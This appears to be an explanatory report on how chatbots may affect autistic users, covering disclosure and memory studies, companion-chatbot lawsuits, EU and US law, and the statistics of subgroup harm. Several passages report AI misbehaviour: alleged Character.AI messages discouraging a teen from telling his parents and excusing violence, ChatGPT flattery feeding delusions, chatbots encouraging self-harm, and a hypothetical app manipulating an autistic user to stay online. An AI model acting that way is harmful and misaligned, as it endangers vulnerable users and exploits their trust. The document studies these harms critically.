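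Autistic users don't always want to mask less. In one question, someone whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" in meetings asked how to act more normal. Both models gave practical tips without the instructions, but rejected the goal before offering help when they had them. No autistic people rated the replies. Some would welcome that rejection, but many of the people who volunteered to practise with Noora might have preferred the tips.

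Gupta and Buryi think the very low scores for infantilizing and stereotyping count against the idea that chatbots are broadly patronizing to neurodivergent users. But they acknowledge that these scores are unreliable because the two scoring models disagreed so much. The study also didn't measure how often the models advised declining an invitation, so it's unclear whether newer models still do what Wohn and colleagues found.

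*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested newer models on harmless multi-step tasks and included the kind of control that the autism experiment lacked. GPT-5.2 scored 62.3% on task completion with no information about the user, 55.7% when the user described their job and hobbies, and 51.9% when the description also mentioned a mental health condition. More than half of the drop came from the description of job and hobbies alone. The effects varied between models and weren't always statistically reliable, and a mental health condition isn't autism. Still, the result shows why a test of disclosure should include an irrelevant personal detail as a control.

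Bias found in older models sometimes disappears. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no measurable difference by race or sex in newer open-weight models' decisions about pain, although early models had shown such gaps. The same model families still showed bias in other tasks, such as recruitment. Researchers would need to test social advice again to learn whether disclosing autism still changes it.

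### When the chatbot remembers

In the autism experiment, the user disclosed the diagnosis in the same message as the dilemma. Many chatbots now save facts about users and add them to later conversations. Someone who mentions being autistic while asking about noisy offices could, months later, get more cautious advice about going on a date without knowing why.

Users often don't choose what a chatbot saves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people and found that users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember something in only 4% of cases. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of the users, although OpenAI's policy is not to store such details unless asked.

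Models also have trouble ignoring irrelevant memories. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models sets of invented memories followed by a question. In the median model, irrelevant memories improperly affected the answer in 53% of the cases designed to test this. In a separate set of cases about users' beliefs and identities, the median model slanted its answer to fit the memories 97% of the time instead of answering objectively. The researchers had searched for cases that made models fail, so these figures greatly overstate how often this happens in ordinary use. They still show that models can't be relied on to leave a stored diagnosis out of an unrelated answer.

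A chatbot's memory also helps disabled users. Seven of the 12 people Taheri and colleagues interviewed were glad not to have to explain their needs again. But after the wheelchair user with muscular dystrophy mentioned once that caregivers prepared things in the morning, the assistant added a reminder to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed. Few of those interviewed were neurodivergent, but an autistic user could easily have a similar experience after mentioning noise or routine.

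Several participants in that study told assistants what they needed without naming a condition, for example by asking for wheelchair-accessible outings. An autistic user could ask for literal wording or a warning about loud venues. This seems sensible because the model has less to infer, but nobody has compared how this and naming the diagnosis affect social advice. It also may not keep the diagnosis private. One blind participant believed ChatGPT had inferred their blindness from the material they uploaded.

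An autistic participant interviewed by Wohn and colleagues recommended asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers. This is a small version of the paired-prompt test that anyone can try. If memory is on, however, the chatbot may still use the disclosure when answering the question that leaves it out, so the user needs a temporary chat that doesn't draw on saved memories. Researchers could test the effect of memory by moving "I am autistic" from the question into the saved memories and rerunning the invitation dilemmas.

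## Court cases and laws on companion chatbots and disabled users

The lawsuits over companion chatbots concern serious harm. At least three of the users involved reportedly had a diagnosis of autism or Asperger's syndrome, but no court has ruled on whether the diagnosis made them more vulnerable. The European Union bans AI that exploits a person's disability, while American legislators have focused on children.

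### The Texas suit

In December 2024, a mother identified in court as A.F. sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, on behalf of her 17-year-old son, J.F. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as well as Google and its parent company. A second family joined the suit on behalf of an 11-year-old girl. The families' *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) describes J.F. as "a typical kid with high functioning autism" until about April 2023, when he downloaded the app at 15. Apple's store rated the app suitable from age 12, so his parents' controls didn't block it.

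The lawyers allege that J.F. almost stopped talking within months, lost twenty pounds, had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house, and became violent when his parents took his phone. In November 2023 his mother found his conversations with the app's characters. According to the complaint, one character told him about its own self-harm without being asked, and he later injured himself. When he said he would show his parents the injuries, another replied that they didn't "sound like the type of people to care". A third suggested that killing parents might be an understandable response to limits on screen time. The lawyers acknowledge that one character urged him to call a hotline. They blame the app's design, which they say favours agreement and long conversations over safety.

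Autism plays a small part in this argument and is not mentioned in any of the complaint's headings, though one heading gives "incomplete brain development" as the reason adolescents are susceptible. A case based on age was probably easier to make, since the app had been offered to twelve-year-olds and nobody had studied how it affected autistic teenagers.

The defendants never had to answer the allegations at a trial. A Google spokesman told reporters that "user safety is a top concern for us" (Michigan Public, 2024), and the founders didn't respond to requests for comment. Character Technologies sought private arbitration. In *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), A.F. told a US Senate subcommittee that the company relied on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100, and then refused to take part in the arbitration. Her lawyers had argued that any such contract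 was void. By then her son was living in a residential treatment centre. She asked the senators to require safety testing and independent certification before companies release AI products, but didn't ask for separate tests with autistic children.

### The ruling in Garcia

The most important ruling came in another case, which Megan Garcia brought in Florida against the same companies and founders after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots, mainly ones based on *Game of Thrones*. Blavity reported that he had a diagnosis of mild Asperger's syndrome, which clinicians now include in autism. The summary of Garcia's allegations in the *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) mentions diagnoses of anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, but not autism. The judge therefore had no reason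 to consider whether the app posed a particular danger to autistic users.

The defendants had asked the judge to dismiss the case without a trial. They argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, and that the law on defective products didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. When ruling on such a request, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would support a legal claim, so the May 2025 order didn't establish what had caused Setzer's death.

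The judge let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks, no way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms.

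This distinction would matter in a case about autistic users. If a companion chatbot ignored users' attempts to end a conversation, and autistic people found it especially hard to leave, a lawyer could call that a design defect. A product claim based on one piece of bad advice about a friendship would be harder to make, because the complaint would be about what the chatbot expressed. Other courts don't have to follow the district judge's order, though, and the parties settled before anyone could appeal a final judgment.

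### Settlements and bankruptcy

Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that the settlement covered several suits over injuries to underage users.

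The final dismissals came on 15 October in Garcia's case and 21 October in A.F.'s, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a tracker on an app maker's website that cites the court dockets. Both were with prejudice, which means the families can't bring the same claims again. Moen found no ruling on the merits in A.F.'s case, and the terms of Garcia's settlement aren't on the docket. A settlement isn't an admission that the allegations were true. As of 25 October, Moen had found no court ruling holding a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

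Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to sell the business by early December and would close the platform if it found no suitable buyer. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to Character Technologies' intellectual property. The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company also blamed high development costs and had debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

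A closure could also harm autistic users who depend on a character. They would lose it much as children lost Moxie, though this time with some warning and a chance to download their conversations. Nobody seems to have asked a court to consider these users' interests alongside those of the families who were harmed.

### Suits against OpenAI

At least one person who has sued OpenAI is autistic. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old autistic man with no previous diagnosis of mental illness, had developed delusions while discussing his theory of faster-than-light travel with ChatGPT. He sued in November 2025, alleging that ChatGPT's flattery had contributed to his breakdown. OpenAI said it was reviewing the lawsuits filed that month and that it trained ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people towards real-world support.

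Most publicity about these suits concerns people with other vulnerabilities, or none. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organization that represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October 2026. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide and, according to his family's lawyers, had no history of mental health problems. The other two concern people who allegedly developed psychosis after months of conversation with ChatGPT. The lawyers don't describe any of the three as autistic. If the allegations are right, ChatGPT can seriously harm people with no obvious risk factors, so protecting only users with a diagnosis would miss many who need protection.

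### What one person's case can show

In a conversation log in the Texas complaint, J.F. considers asking his parents for help, a character discourages him, and he answers, "You're right". If the log is accurate, the chatbot failed badly in a situation where most people would agree on the right response. Such a log can show how harm might arise, and a developer doesn't need to know how common these failures are before looking for and fixing them.

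It is much harder to tell whether the chatbot caused J.F.'s decline. Becoming seriously ill could lead a teenager both to withdraw from his family and to spend more time on an app. J.F.'s lawyers also chose which messages to quote from those his parents had managed to save, and Character Technologies held the rest. Experts for both sides could have examined the full record and his earlier medical history at a trial, but the settlement ended that opportunity, at least in public.

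It is even less clear what part autism played. J.F.'s parents had started teaching him at home because, they say, his school wasn't following his special education plan. This may have left him with fewer people outside the family to tell him that a character's messages were nonsense. In that case, the failure to accommodate his disability would have increased the risk, and an equally isolated non-autistic teenager might have been just as vulnerable. He may also have taken the characters' declarations of love more literally than other teenagers would. There isn't enough evidence in the complaint to distinguish between these explanations.

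A collection of cases cannot show how often harm occurs. Suppose that three of twenty publicized cases involved autistic people. That 15% would be about five times the share of American eight-year-olds who are autistic. But if autistic people also made up 15% of the heaviest users, they would be at no greater risk than other heavy users. Journalists and lawyers also choose which cases to pursue, and may prefer a plaintiff whom the public will see as vulnerable.

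In *AI Chatbots* (2026), Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislators, describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm only 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10% of cases. This is strong evidence that safeguards can fail repeatedly, but the figures don't apply to ordinary users because everyone in the study had reported being harmed.

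### The EU's ban on exploiting a disability

European law could apply to a companion chatbot even if no one has died or sued. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban that month, but the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on its meaning.

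The ban applies only if all of its conditions are met. To see how they work, suppose a developer trains a companion app to keep every user online for as long as possible. The app learns to bring up railway timetables just as an autistic man says goodnight, because that keeps him online longest. He now sleeps four hours a night and is close to losing his job.

A company must have placed the system on the EU market or put it into service, or someone must be using it there. An American company that offers the app to people in Germany would meet this condition.

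The man must also have a vulnerability due to his disability. The Act uses the definition of disability in EU accessibility law, which covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments that, together with barriers in society, may hinder someone's participation. Many autistic people would meet this definition, but a regulator would still have to identify something about the man's autism that the app could exploit, such as great difficulty turning away from an intense interest.

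Loneliness makes this condition harder to apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, loneliness, which anyone can experience, doesn't count as a specific social or economic situation. A lawyer for a lonely autistic man might argue that his loneliness results from his disability, because workplaces and social events don't accommodate him. That argument seems reasonable but is untested. A separate clause that bans some manipulative and deceptive techniques, whoever the user is, might fit better.

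Next, the system has to exploit the vulnerability. Under the guidelines, this means using it in a harmful way. This may be the hardest condition to meet. The developer could say that the app tries to keep everyone talking and doesn't identify which users are autistic. The case against the developer would be much stronger if the app had learned from the man's own conversations that timetables stop him from leaving, even if it had never stored the word "autism". The case would be weaker if he just liked talking about trains and the app answered his questions.

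The exploitation must have "the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting" his behaviour, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the developer intended the distortion. Long use isn't distortion by itself. Better evidence would be that he repeatedly tried to stop, or that he went to bed on time when the company turned the goodnight prompts off.

Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Under the Act, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can accumulate over time. Months of lost sleep and the loss of a job would probably be enough, while an occasional late night wouldn't. The regulator would also have to link the harm to the app, which would be difficult if the man had already slept badly for years.

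The goodnight prompts in this example might well break the law, but an app that only answers users, at any hour, probably wouldn't. Two of the guidelines' examples support this distinction: a game that analyzes individual children's behavior and gives them unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play, and a therapeutic chatbot that exploits users' mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products.

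Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That gives developers a reason to find out how their products affect disabled people, but the clause doesn't require any particular test. A company that has never studied its effects on autistic users separately may not know it is exploiting them, and a regulator will have trouble proving the exploitation.

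### California's law and Virginia's study

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, sets duties for companies that operate companion chatbots, with extra duties toward users the company knows to be minors. In Virginia, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) reviewed the subject after legislators had considered two chatbot bills, and recommended that they try again to pass legislation.

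| | California's law, as signed | JCOTS's six principles |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding | Advice to legislators |
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Any chatbot people use for companionship |
| People protected | All users, with more for known minors | All users from extreme harm, with policy options for minors |
| Disability named | No | No |
| Separate tests for groups of users | Not required | Not specified |

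Under the California law, a company must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. It must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing them sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

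Under these rules, a working crisis procedure might have directed J.F. to help when he mentioned injuring himself. The reminders would have done little, because his parents already limited his free screen time to two hours a day. He would have lost the extra protection for minors when he turned 18, although he would still have been autistic.

From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A single total for all users can't show whether a chatbot recognizes distress when an autistic person describes it in flat or unusual language. The law would be more useful here if it also required companies to test for such failures.

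JCOTS found documented harm among both adults and minors, and concluded that it makes little sense to regulate "AI companions" separately from general chatbots that people use in the same way. It noted that the right safeguards may vary with people's psychological profiles, mentioning age and attachment style in particular. It also criticized the lack of independent, verifiable safety testing. Its principles include mandatory transparency, respect for users' choices, and involving affected communities. Legislators could use any of these principles to ask for separate results for disabled users.

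National politics partly explains why so much of the legislation is about children. Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and ten of the bills included provisions specifically for minors. A White House order had discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. According to JCOTS, several states focused on minors because of this exception, not because evidence showed that disabled adults were safe.

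Extending children's protections to autistic adults would be a poor solution. A company would have to find out who was autistic, so people who wanted to keep their diagnosis private would have to disclose it or go without protection. Many would also resent having their conversations restricted like a child's. Controls that anyone can switch on, such as a firm nightly cutoff or a ban on pleas for the user to stay, would avoid both problems. The company would still need to check that the chatbot followed these settings and that autistic users found them easy to use.

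### What a company must prove to sell a treatment

Catherine Lord has proposed that AI for autistic users go through trials like new drugs. Existing law comes closer to this when a company says its product treats autism. In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat a condition can count as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the intention largely by what the company says about the product. "Reduces social communication difficulties in autistic children" is a medical claim, but "a friend who is always there for you" generally isn't, even if thousands of autistic people use the chatbot as a therapist. EU law also relies on the manufacturer's intended purpose, and requires clinical evidence that a medical device is safe and performs as claimed.

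The closest well-documented example is EndeavorRx, a video game intended to improve attention in children aged 8 to 12 with certain types of ADHD. The FDA authorized it in 2020 after reviewing studies of more than 600 children. In the main trial, published by Kollins and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health*, 348 children with ADHD played either EndeavorRx or an educational word game for four weeks. The EndeavorRx group improved more on a computerized attention test, but parents' ratings of symptoms improved about equally in both groups, so the advantage on the test may not have made much difference at home.

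Adverse events that might have been due to the treatment, mainly frustration and headaches, affected 12 of the 180 children who played EndeavorRx and three of the 168 who played the word game. Most autism robot studies have documented harm much less thoroughly, and companies don't need comparable data to launch a general companion chatbot.

Medical-device rules therefore require evidence from the people a product is meant to treat, but only if the company intends to treat them. They also give companies a reason to avoid research and treatment claims. A developer that advertises its companion as a treatment, after a study finds that it reduces anxiety in autistic adults, takes on the duties of a device manufacturer. Competitors can usually avoid those duties by selling the same software as a friend, even if they have done no research.

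## How an average over all users can hide harm to a group

The makers of EndeavorRx had to test it on children with ADHD, but research on general chatbots mostly reports an average over all users. If a small group gets worse while everyone else improves slightly, the average will usually still improve, and most trials are too small to detect the difference between the two groups.

### The arithmetic of a small group

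Suppose a group makes up a share $p$ of all users. The average effect of a chatbot is then

$$\text{average effect} = p \times \text{effect in the group} + (1-p) \times \text{effect in the rest}$$

As an invented example, take a companion app that suits most people but not the 3% of its users who are autistic. Their well-being falls by 0.50 standard deviations, while everyone else's rises by 0.10:

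$$0.03 \times (-0.50) + 0.97 \times 0.10 = -0.015 + 0.097 = 0.082$$

The company can truthfully report an average gain of 0.082, even though each autistic user lost five times as much as each of the other users gained. The average would have been 0.10 if the app had suited everyone, and nobody would notice such a small difference. The average would fall below zero only if the autistic users each lost more than three standard deviations, which would be an enormous effect.

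The harm wouldn't show in the spread of scores either. If the app changed every autistic user's score by −0.50 and everyone else's by +0.10, the standard deviation among its users would rise by only about 0.5%.

The average correctly shows whether users gained overall. But a company that looks only at the average never has to consider the ethical question of whether a small gain for 97% of users justifies a large loss for 3%.

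The same thing happens with rare, serious harms. Suppose that 1% of the autistic users and 0.1% of the others have a crisis that puts them in hospital:

$$0.03 \times 1\% + 0.97 \times 0.1\% = 0.127\%$$

Among a million users, there would be 1,270 crises. The 30,000 autistic users would make up 3% of users but have 300 of the crises, or 24%. A company that counted only the total would see 1,270 crises instead of the 1,000 it would see if autistic users had the same risk as everyone else, and it might attribute the increase to better reporting. A company that separated the figures would still need to know how often autistic people have such crises without the app, since their risk may be higher for other reasons.

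### Why splitting an ordinary trial fails

The obvious remedy is to run a trial and look at the autistic participants separately. Suppose that 1,000 people take part, half of whom use the app for a month. If 3% are autistic, that is 30 people, or 15 in each half. In standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 15 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{15} + \frac{1}{15}} \approx 0.37$$

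To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the estimate in this trial has to be at least 0.72 standard deviations, or about 1.96 times the standard error. If the true harm is 0.50 standard deviations, the estimate will be that large only about 28% of the time. This percentage is the trial's power, the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

In about seven trials out of ten, the researchers would find no significant harm to autistic users, and the company could say so in its safety report. In about one trial in twelve, autistic users would appear to benefit. When a trial did find significant harm, its estimate would be too high, because only estimates of 0.72 or more count as significant.

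To have the usual 80% power to detect an effect of 0.50, researchers would need about 128 autistic participants, 64 in each half. If 3% of the general public is autistic, a study that recruited from the public without seeking out autistic people would need about 4,270 participants ($128 / 0.03$) to include that many.

Rare harms are even harder to detect. If none of the 30 autistic participants has a crisis, the true rate could still be nearly 10%, because at a rate of 9.5% there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 30 people. Only 15 of the 30 used the app, so by the same standard the rate among app users could be about 18%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 autistic users with no crises.

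Oversampling makes the trial much smaller, because researchers can recruit as many autistic people as they need and fewer of everyone else. To describe users in general, they then have to apply the averaging formula again, using each group's real share of users. If 300 of the 1,000 participants in the invented trial were autistic, the plain average would be a loss of 0.08. With the real shares, 3% and 97%, the average would again be a gain of 0.082.

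An average over only autistic users could also hide harm to those who live alone or who have an intellectual disability. Each further split leaves fewer people to study, so researchers need a reason for choosing the groups they test.

### False alarms

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. At the 5% level, a test has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. If researchers run 20 independent tests and the app affects every group equally, the chance of at least one false alarm is

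$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

A team that splits its results by age, gender, income, diagnosis and so on will therefore probably find some group that the app seems to harm or help. Tests on the same participants aren't fully independent, so the exact figure varies, but the problem remains. False alarms can hurt people too, because a company that wrongly concluded that its chatbot harmed autistic adults might restrict their conversations needlessly.

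Pre-specification means writing down, before seeing any results, which groups and outcomes the researchers will test and how. This stops them from running 20 tests and reporting only the one that gave a significant result, though it doesn't make any single test more reliable. Researchers can also require stronger evidence from each test. With 20 tests, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.25%. This would reduce the power of the invented trial from 28% to about 5%, so pre-specifying two or three groups is much better than correcting for 20.

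An interaction test checks whether the effect in one group differs from the effect in another. Researchers often skip it and instead compare whether the effect is statistically significant in each group. Suppose the app improves well-being by an estimated 0.15 in both autistic and non-autistic participants. The result is significant for the 970 non-autistic participants but not for the 30 autistic participants. Someone might then report that the app works for everyone except autistic people, though the two estimates are identical. An interaction test would subtract one estimate from the other, giving a difference of zero.

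The interaction test needs a lot of data. In the original example, the true effects differ by 0.60, but with 15 autistic people in each half, the 95% confidence interval for that difference extends about 0.73 either way. It also can't replace checking whether autistic users are worse off, because an app that harms everybody equally produces no interaction.

Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting each group's own result and using the overall average for everyone. It moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and further when the group is small. Suppose effects in different groups typically differ from the average by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the 30 autistic participants show a loss of 0.50, partial pooling would shrink it to about 0.05. With 128 autistic participants, the same loss would shrink only to about 0.24.

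Partial pooling greatly reduces false alarms when researchers compare many groups. But it shrinks the estimate of a real loss of 0.50 just as much as it shrinks one that arose by chance, so it can hide harm to a small group, as the overall average does. It is a good way to compare 20 groups, but a poor substitute for recruiting enough people from a group there is already reason to worry about.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

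OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest randomized trials of chatbot use, reported by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use that disrupts everyday life.

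On average, the assigned conditions made no significant difference to any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse, but they may have talked to it more because they were getting lonelier. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was good or bad for the average participant.

The first version of the paper also examined which users did worse. After adjusting for initial loneliness, the researchers found that people who became attached to others easily and people who avoided their own emotions were lonelier at the end. People who had used companion chatbots before became more dependent on ChatGPT. Fang and colleagues call these analyses exploratory. The results are also not strictly subgroup effects, because everyone in the study used a chatbot. People who avoid their emotions might have become lonelier over the same four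 weeks without one.

The first version did include some interaction tests, which examined whether the effects of the assigned conditions depended on people's starting scores. Among people who already socialized little, those assigned personal topics ended up socializing slightly less ($p = 0.02$). Comparing two voices with text, and two kinds of topic with free choice, on four outcomes makes 16 tests, so one $p$-value of 0.02 is unremarkable, though the result would be worrying for isolated autistic users if it were reliable. The first version also reported some average effects of voice and topic, but the revised abstract reports no significant effects of the conditions.

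The main text gives no results for autistic people or people with ADHD. The closest result is in a summary table, which lists alexithymia, difficulty identifying one's own feelings, among the traits of people who ended the trial less lonely or more sociable. This might be mildly encouraging because alexithymia is more common in autistic people, but most people with a trait linked to autism aren't autistic.

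The trial may also have lost many of the people most relevant to this question. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished. The researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, which probably removed a larger share of people with ADHD than of other people. Anyone who quit because the conversations upset them would also be missing from the results. At the same 39% completion rate, a general-population trial would have to enrol about 11,000 people to end up with 128 autistic participants.

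### Character.AI users with few friends

The best-known result about vulnerable users comes from a Stanford survey of 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*). Of these adults, 237 also donated their conversations.

More intense use was associated with higher well-being ($\beta = 0.27$). But the 12% who gave companionship as their main reason for using the app had lower well-being than others who used it equally intensely ($\beta = -0.48$). A company that reported only the average would hide this second result. The survey can't show which came first, because unhappiness may lead people to look for companionship.

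Zhang and colleagues then found that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger in people who used the app more intensely and in those who confided in it more. But both differences were significant under only one of the study's three measures of companionship use, people's stated main reason for using the app. Neither was significant when the researchers relied on how people described their relationship with the chatbot.

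They also found that people with small networks of friends and relatives were slightly more likely than people with large ones to use the app for companionship, and had much lower well-being in general. But the link between companionship use and low well-being didn't differ significantly with network size ($\beta = 0.07$, $p = 0.51$).

The researchers also used an equivalence test, with a margin of 0.10, to conclude that any difference was too small to matter. This is hard to reconcile with the 95% confidence interval for the same coefficient, −0.14 to 0.28, which extends past that margin on both sides. The published figures make sense if the test used a different scale, on which a difference counts for less when fewer people are in the companionship group. On that scale, a sizeable effect on 12% of users can look negligible, much as it can in an average. The survey provides no good evidence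 that companionship use is worse for isolated people, but it doesn't establish that such use is equally bad for everyone.

Stanford University's announcement, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*, was much more definite, reporting that people with limited networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The survey was given only once, so it couldn't measure a change. One of its results even points the other way, because intense use was more strongly associated with higher well-being among people with small networks than among those with large ones. The researchers instead emphasize that having a large network was associated with a smaller advantage in well-being among heavy users than among lighter users. Both are accurate descriptions of the same result, but it doesn't show what effect the chatbot had.

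The survey did not record neurodivergence. The supplement to the published article, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), lists the background questions, which covered gender, age, relationship status and how long people had used the app. One participant volunteered that the chatbot had made work easier because of a learning disability, but it is unknown how many others had a similar reason.

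Because the researchers asked about gender, they could show that non-binary participants were more likely than women to use the app mainly for companionship, even though only 5% of participants, or about 58 people, were non-binary. A question about autism might have produced a comparable result.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for a trial. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for either 14 days or one day. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

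Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the people who went two weeks without AI than in those who went one day. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Some participants described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from ChatGPT. These effects are small, and the trial was designed to detect one of 0.30. In the one-day group, 26% missed the final survey, compared with 14% in the two-week group, but the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this.

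Zhao and colleagues found that the effect on loneliness was larger in people who had used ChatGPT for longer ($p = 0.021$), but didn't vary with how much time they spent on it each day. This is better subgroup evidence than most because it comes from an interaction test in a randomized trial, the result would still be just significant after correcting for the two tests, and the researchers had balanced the two groups on both characteristics from the start. Early adopters may still differ from other people in ways that explain the larger effect.

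The main text doesn't split the results by neurodivergence, so the average could hide harm to neurodivergent people from losing a chatbot. Many autistic people use ChatGPT to understand messages and write replies, so two weeks without it might leave them with less human contact. Suppose that 3% of participants became lonelier by 0.50 standard deviations and the rest became less lonely by 0.12. Average loneliness would still fall by about 0.10 standard deviations, which is what the trial found. When researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, about 9% of the answers described worse or mixed experiences. These answers don't prove that the break harmed a particular group, since some people have a bad fortnight anyway.

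Everyone in the trial had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. A person who can't send an email without ChatGPT would be unlikely to accept, so the trial probably excluded many of the people who would find the break hardest.

### Other recent trials

Trials that give people a chatbot have had mixed results. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a two-week study of 296 new university students. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who chatted with a supportive AI did no better than those who wrote a sentence a day in a journal. Fortune (2026) reports on an experiment that it calls one of the largest causal tests so far of whether chatbots ease loneliness. Participants ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested that in some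 cases a conversation with AI may prolong brooding and make a person less inclined to go out. His guess is about some users, so an average over all participants can't test it.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that, in a trial with 486 participants, loneliness fell faster among students who used the Flourish app for six weeks than among students who didn't have it. The researchers checked whether the benefits varied with demographics or initial mental health, and found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. That correction reduces false positives, but a trial of this size could easily miss a difference in a small group.

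*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The word games were more habit-forming than the companion, which had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. However, people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported a larger effect on their dealings with others. This is a plausible explanation of why users might differ, but it relies on self-reports.

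Researchers can also average over different versions of a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users over 20 sessions. Only comparing people who have a chatbot with people who don't would miss differences between these versions.

Longer studies are mostly observational. PsyPost reports on a year-long study in which loneliness and the use of chatbots for companionship each tended to precede more of the other. But more chatbot use didn't predict a later decline in social connection, and the researchers urged caution because their analyses were exploratory.

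### How many autistic people took part

The table shows roughly how many autistic people each randomized trial would have included if 1% to 3% of its participants were autistic. The real numbers could be higher, because autistic people may be more likely to volunteer for research on chatbots.

| Trial | Participants | Autistic participants expected | In each group compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 10–29 | 1–3 |
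| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 6–19 | 3–9 |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | 486 | 5–15 | 2–7 |
| UBC Psychology | 296 | 3–9 | 1–3 |
| Companion or word games | 183 | 2–5 | 1–3 |

Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people in each group. Even if participants in all five trials had been asked whether they were autistic, the combined data would have covered between 26 and 77 autistic people altogether. The interventions also differed widely, from a supportive AI friend to two weeks without ChatGPT, so the combined result would be another average that was hard to interpret.

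## Testing companion models separately for autistic users

Trials of chatbot use have included too few autistic people to show whether chatbots affect them differently. Developers can test their models separately for autistic users without waiting for larger trials, because much of their pre-release testing examines only the model's answers. They could easily repeat some of these tests with users who say they are autistic.

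### What developers test now

A system card is a developer's published report on its tests of a new model. The safety and health sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) divide users into groups only by age. OpenAI has stricter rules for users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and it tests the model against those rules in six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance, and age-restricted goods or dangerous activities. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor in all six.

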